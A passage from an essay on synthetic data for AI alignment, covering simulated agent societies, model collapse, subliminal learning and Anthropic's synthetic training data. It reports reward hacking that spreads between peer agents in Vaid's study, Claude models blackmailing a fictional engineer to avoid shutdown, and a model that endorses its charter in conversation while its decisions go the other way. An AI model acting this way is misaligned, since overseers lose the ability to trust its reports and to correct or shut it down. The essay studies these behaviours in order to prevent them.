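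The researchers ran 450 simulations with scripted characters and 450 with separate agents on each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and GPT-4 graded how well the characters achieved their goals. The scripted characters did significantly better, and human readers found their conversations more natural. Scripted characters always reached a deal when haggling over a price, while separate agents tended to leave if a deal looked unlikely. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations gave only limited improvement when the model had to play one character without knowing the other's goals.

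SANDBOX isn't scripted in this way, since each agent writes its own drafts and comments. But the agents have very little to hide from one another, because they see the same question and have no private goals. No agent plays the person asking how to get money out of a bank, who does have a private goal.

The agents may also be too agreeable. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes its behaviour too uniform and cooperative to simulate a person well, and that prompting alone doesn't correct this. They instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. It came first or joint first on 8 of 23 tests of simulating people, more than any single frontier model.

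This matters less for SANDBOX than it would for a study of human behaviour, because SANDBOX is meant to produce good advice, and an overly polite critic can still notice that an answer would help a thief. The greater danger is that a hundred similar critics miss the same fault, or approve of a bland answer that a person would find useless.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, measured how much cooperative simulators can distort results. An agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 percent of its tasks with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4 percent when three leading commercial models simulated the user.

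To address this, they trained a simulator with nine billion parameters on human conversations, including people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 realistic habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and the advantage held with all nine user simulators that were new to them. Those nine test users were also models, so the size of the benefit with real people is less certain.

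In MIMESIS, unlike in Stable Alignment, the agent being trained takes part in multi-turn conversations and learns from their outcomes. But it is trained to complete tasks, and any social values it learns are a by-product.

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) is closer to Stable Alignment because it trains a smaller model on recorded interactions that another model has rated and filtered. The trained seven-billion-parameter model matched a GPT-4-based agent at achieving social goals and also became safer, although the training didn't target safety. Language-model judges overestimated the abilities of agents trained this way, which is a good reason to give the human ratings of Stable Alignment more weight than any score from its simulated observers.

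### When peers spread cheating

Agents can also learn bad norms from their peers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade workarounds and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

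When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent somewhat overstates the influence of teammates, because agents on teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In an experiment that better isolates the teammates' influence, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

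Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

In Vaid's set-up, a teammate's cheat gives an agent working code for a test that honest code can't pass, so part of the effect may come from learning a method rather than a norm. SANDBOX agents, by contrast, discuss social questions, and they see a peer's draft in order to criticise it rather than copy it.

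Two results are still relevant to SANDBOX's design. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it. SANDBOX agents also have to stay consistent with their stored answers, so a bad answer in memory could persist in a similar way. But criticism was effective if it came early enough. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. SANDBOX uses the right order, since agents criticise a draft before its revision enters memory.

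Neither system changes the agents' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But Stable Alignment then trains another model on the recorded exchanges, so a mistake that the observers rate highly could outlast the simulation. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set would produce lasting misalignment.

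## The case for synthetic data as a scalable source of alignment

Stable Alignment depends on a broader idea, that synthetic data can replace much of what people now write or label. Liu, Wei and colleagues defend that idea in a survey, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (2024). They argue that human data is scarce in many fields, expensive to label and uneven, since annotators differ in style and care. A generator can produce large amounts of data to fit a specific need, such as more examples in languages that have little text online. They also argue that models approaching or passing human level will need data of "better-than-average-human quality" to keep improving.

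The survey says that pessimists expect fresh text to run out in 2050 and images in 2060, citing *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). These dates are much too late to be the pessimistic ones. Their 2024 revision estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their research group, Epoch AI, explained that the revision gave a later date for high-quality text than the original did, partly because models can train on the same text several times. The original date for such text must therefore have been even earlier, and 2050 is probably the latest date in a range for low-quality text.

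The correction makes the shortage of text more urgent than Liu and colleagues suggested, but the shortage matters less for alignment than for general training because people can always rate more answers. The difficulty is paying them and finding raters who can judge work better than their own.

That second difficulty is the more interesting argument for synthetic data, but solving it requires a way to pick out the good examples as well as generate more text. The survey's most convincing cases have one. AlphaGeometry, for example, which was trained on 100 million synthetic examples, proposes steps in a geometry proof, and a separate logic program checks them. Programmers can likewise run generated code to see whether it works.

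### Checking answers with physics and search

Liu had already led a project that used an outside check. In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave language models simple physics questions, such as which of two baseballs lands first if one is heavier. A small model, trained on 200,000 synthetic pairs of questions and code, turned each question into code for the physics engine MuJoCo. MuJoCo simulated the scene, and a program added the result to the prompt as a hint before the language model answered. For the baseballs, the hint was that both land at the same time.

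The test has 39 tasks on subjects such as friction, collisions and free fall. These are the scores for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with no worked examples in the prompt and with five:

| Hint in the prompt | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| Correct simulation | 51.9% | 84.2% |
| Result for the wrong property | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| Incorrect result | 24.6% | 39.6% |

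Correct simulations raised accuracy by 27.9 and 46.0 percentage points. Averaged over six models of different sizes, the gains were 18.4 and 34.2 points. Incorrect simulations eliminated almost all of the improvement, so the benefit depended on the simulation being correct, not just on having a hint.

However, MuJoCo also generated the correct answers, and the code-writing model's training pairs came from templates for the same 39 tasks. A correct hint therefore nearly gives away the answer. The experiment shows that a language model can use a reliable result when given one, a more modest achievement than learning physics.

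SAFE does a similar job for factual claims. It comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which Liu co-authored. A language model splits a long answer into separate facts, looks each one up with Google Search and judges whether the results support it. In the survey, Liu and colleagues say SAFE has human-level accuracy and costs significantly less than human raters. Web pages can be wrong and the model can misread them, but at least the evidence comes from outside the model.

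### What could check a value judgement

Neither tool could grade the answers that Stable Alignment trains on. If someone asks about taking money from a bank to help the poor, a search engine can find the penalty for theft, but it can't determine how much sympathy the reply should show or whether a flat refusal would be too harsh.

Written principles are one possible substitute for human ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rates answers using a small set of principles, and its feedback takes the place of human ratings in RLHF. The survey reports that this "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" performs about as well as RLHF. Anthropic now uses a much more detailed document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which sets out the values it intends Claude models to have.

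People can read a constitution and dispute its principles, which they can hardly do with 100,000 separate ratings. But a constitution can't produce a result directly, as the physics simulator MuJoCo does, because a model still has to interpret it. If the model interprets a principle too broadly, it may make the same mistake in thousands of training examples.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that crude synthetic preferences may miss the nuances of human judgement, and that models trained on them may be easier to jailbreak or may behave deceptively even after safety training. They also expect synthetic data to make benchmarks less trustworthy. Developers often look for leaked test questions by checking the wording, and a generator can reword them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend private benchmarks. Public tests of values, such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA, share this weakness because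 a teacher model that has seen them could pass paraphrases to its student.

Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. The survey cites evidence that reward models, and sometimes people, prefer answers that flatter the user's opinions, so training on human approval can encourage flattery. Jerry Wei, one of the survey's co-authors, had reduced this habit with synthetic examples that teach a model not to be swayed by what the user believes.

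The survey's main remedies are to combine synthetic data with real data and to generate the synthetic data in interactive environments that keep matching the real world as it changes. It doesn't specify how much real data is enough. When the data is meant to teach values, it might be sensible to have people rate a random sample of the generated examples, so that developers could see where the simulated judges go wrong before training on the rest.

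Liu and colleagues also hope that synthetic data will help with scalable oversight. Existing methods simulate debates, reflection or revisions, and they cite Stable Alignment as an example of revision. The researchers propose covering more situations and kinds of media, and using smaller datasets to target particular weaknesses. In one project they cite, models wrote 154 datasets for testing other models, and people verified the quality. The tests revealed new cases in which larger models behave worse than smaller ones.

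That division of labour works as long as people can recognise a good test. It is less clear what they would verify when they can't judge the answers themselves.

The survey leaves open whether a model can generate data better than the data it learned from, and so improve itself repeatedly. A later review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reports that when a model revises text using only its own feedback, the revisions usually stop helping after a few rounds, and that flawed reflection can reinforce the model's mistaken beliefs. An outside checker could supply new information in every round, but no such checker exists for values.

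### Model collapse and the value of real data

Another risk is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models lose rare material first and may eventually produce text that barely resembles the original.

Sampling alone can cause the early losses. Suppose an opinion appears in one of every thousand answers, and a model learns perfectly from 1,000 random answers. The chance that none of them contains the opinion is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the model never expresses the opinion, and neither does any later model trained only on its output.

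Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a 125-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning each generation on text produced by the one before. Performance worsened over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers are more likely to add generated data to old data than to discard the old data. They trained series of small language models both ways. Error rose when each new dataset replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when the datasets accumulated.

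Their mathematical analysis, which uses simple linear models, helps explain why. Take the error from the first round as 1. With replacement, every round adds another 1, so the error after $n$ rounds is $n$. With accumulation, the new data is a shrinking part of the whole, and the error stays below

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

After 100 rounds, replacement gives an error of 100 and accumulation at most about 1.63. Extra volume alone doesn't keep the error bounded. If the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the error is the sum of $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, which grows slowly without limit.

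The language experiments used small models, with at most 125 million parameters, and the "real" data consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt a model's progress. This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the proof concerns whether adding data stops helping, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit across generations. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. They conclude that developers can readily avoid several of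 the catastrophic versions, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so this isn't a neutral verdict, though it fits the evidence fairly well.

Rare data matters a great deal for social values because a minority's moral views may be uncommon in the training text, and a model could lose them while its average score barely changes. Selection may make this worse, since alignment methods, including Stable Alignment, select samples heavily, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse.

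Still, Stable Alignment went through this process only once, so collapse is a weak objection to the published experiment. The objection would be stronger if each aligned model produced the answers and ratings used to train the next. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the same loop can arise when developers repeatedly fine-tune a model that was first trained on real data.

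A single round of training on synthetic data can also help or hurt, depending on the data. The survey had called for research on how the benefits of synthetic data change with scale, and Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to study this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages gave no advantage. Training only on newly generated textbooks did notably worse than training on web text, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict.

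Kang and colleagues also found that generators larger than about eight billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better data. This is a useful correction to the survey, which had said that researchers usually choose the most capable model because its output is of higher quality. But the study measured how well models predict human text, and a stronger model might still write better moral advice. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) examines mathematical reasoning instead, but it also transforms existing pre-training text.

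### Traits that filtering can miss

Checking the content of generated data may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

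If unwanted values could spread in the same way, reading the training data would not reveal them. Simulated observers like those in SANDBOX would miss them too, since they rate only the visible answer.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The system prompt also mattered. In one setting, 50.4 percent of a student's answers named wolves when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9 percent did when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

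This makes subliminal learning unlikely to spread values by accident through every kind of training, but it doesn't rule the effect out in commercial systems. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

### Synthetic data in Claude's training

Anthropic, a commercial laboratory, has published a detailed account of its use of synthetic alignment data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their response to tests in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared the models to act on their own with software tools.

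They first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model avoids the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these only lowered its average rate of misconduct from 22 to 15 percent across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

A dataset of advice, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude advises them, worked better still. To make the data, Claude drafts a question, improves it, answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Three million tokens of this data matched 85 million tokens of the dilemma transcripts, reducing misconduct to about 1 percent. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19 percent.

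Like Back-Scatter, the procedure produces a draft, reviews it and trains on a revision. Anthropic got its result with a written standard and no simulated society. This is good evidence for the survey's claim that developers can make useful alignment data on demand, and it suggests that the standard used for revision matters a great deal.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it has used the techniques from this research on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

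Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to a test can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The advice dataset is more convincing because it is so different from the tests on which it improved results.

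In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can undo the effect of such documents. They invented a trading company and trained a model on 190 million tokens about its charter, which puts fair rules ahead of profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit pointed to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions, or 2 percent, with examples that favoured profit cut this to 13 percent.

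The documents also gave limited help with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another.

Anthropic's more encouraging result on persistence came from reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, so the later training reinforced the earlier training. Baines and colleagues deliberately made the later training conflict with the earlier training, and they caution that their methods may differ from those of leading laboratories. After the 2 percent change, their model still endorsed the charter in conversation at about the same rate, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the reversal in its decisions.
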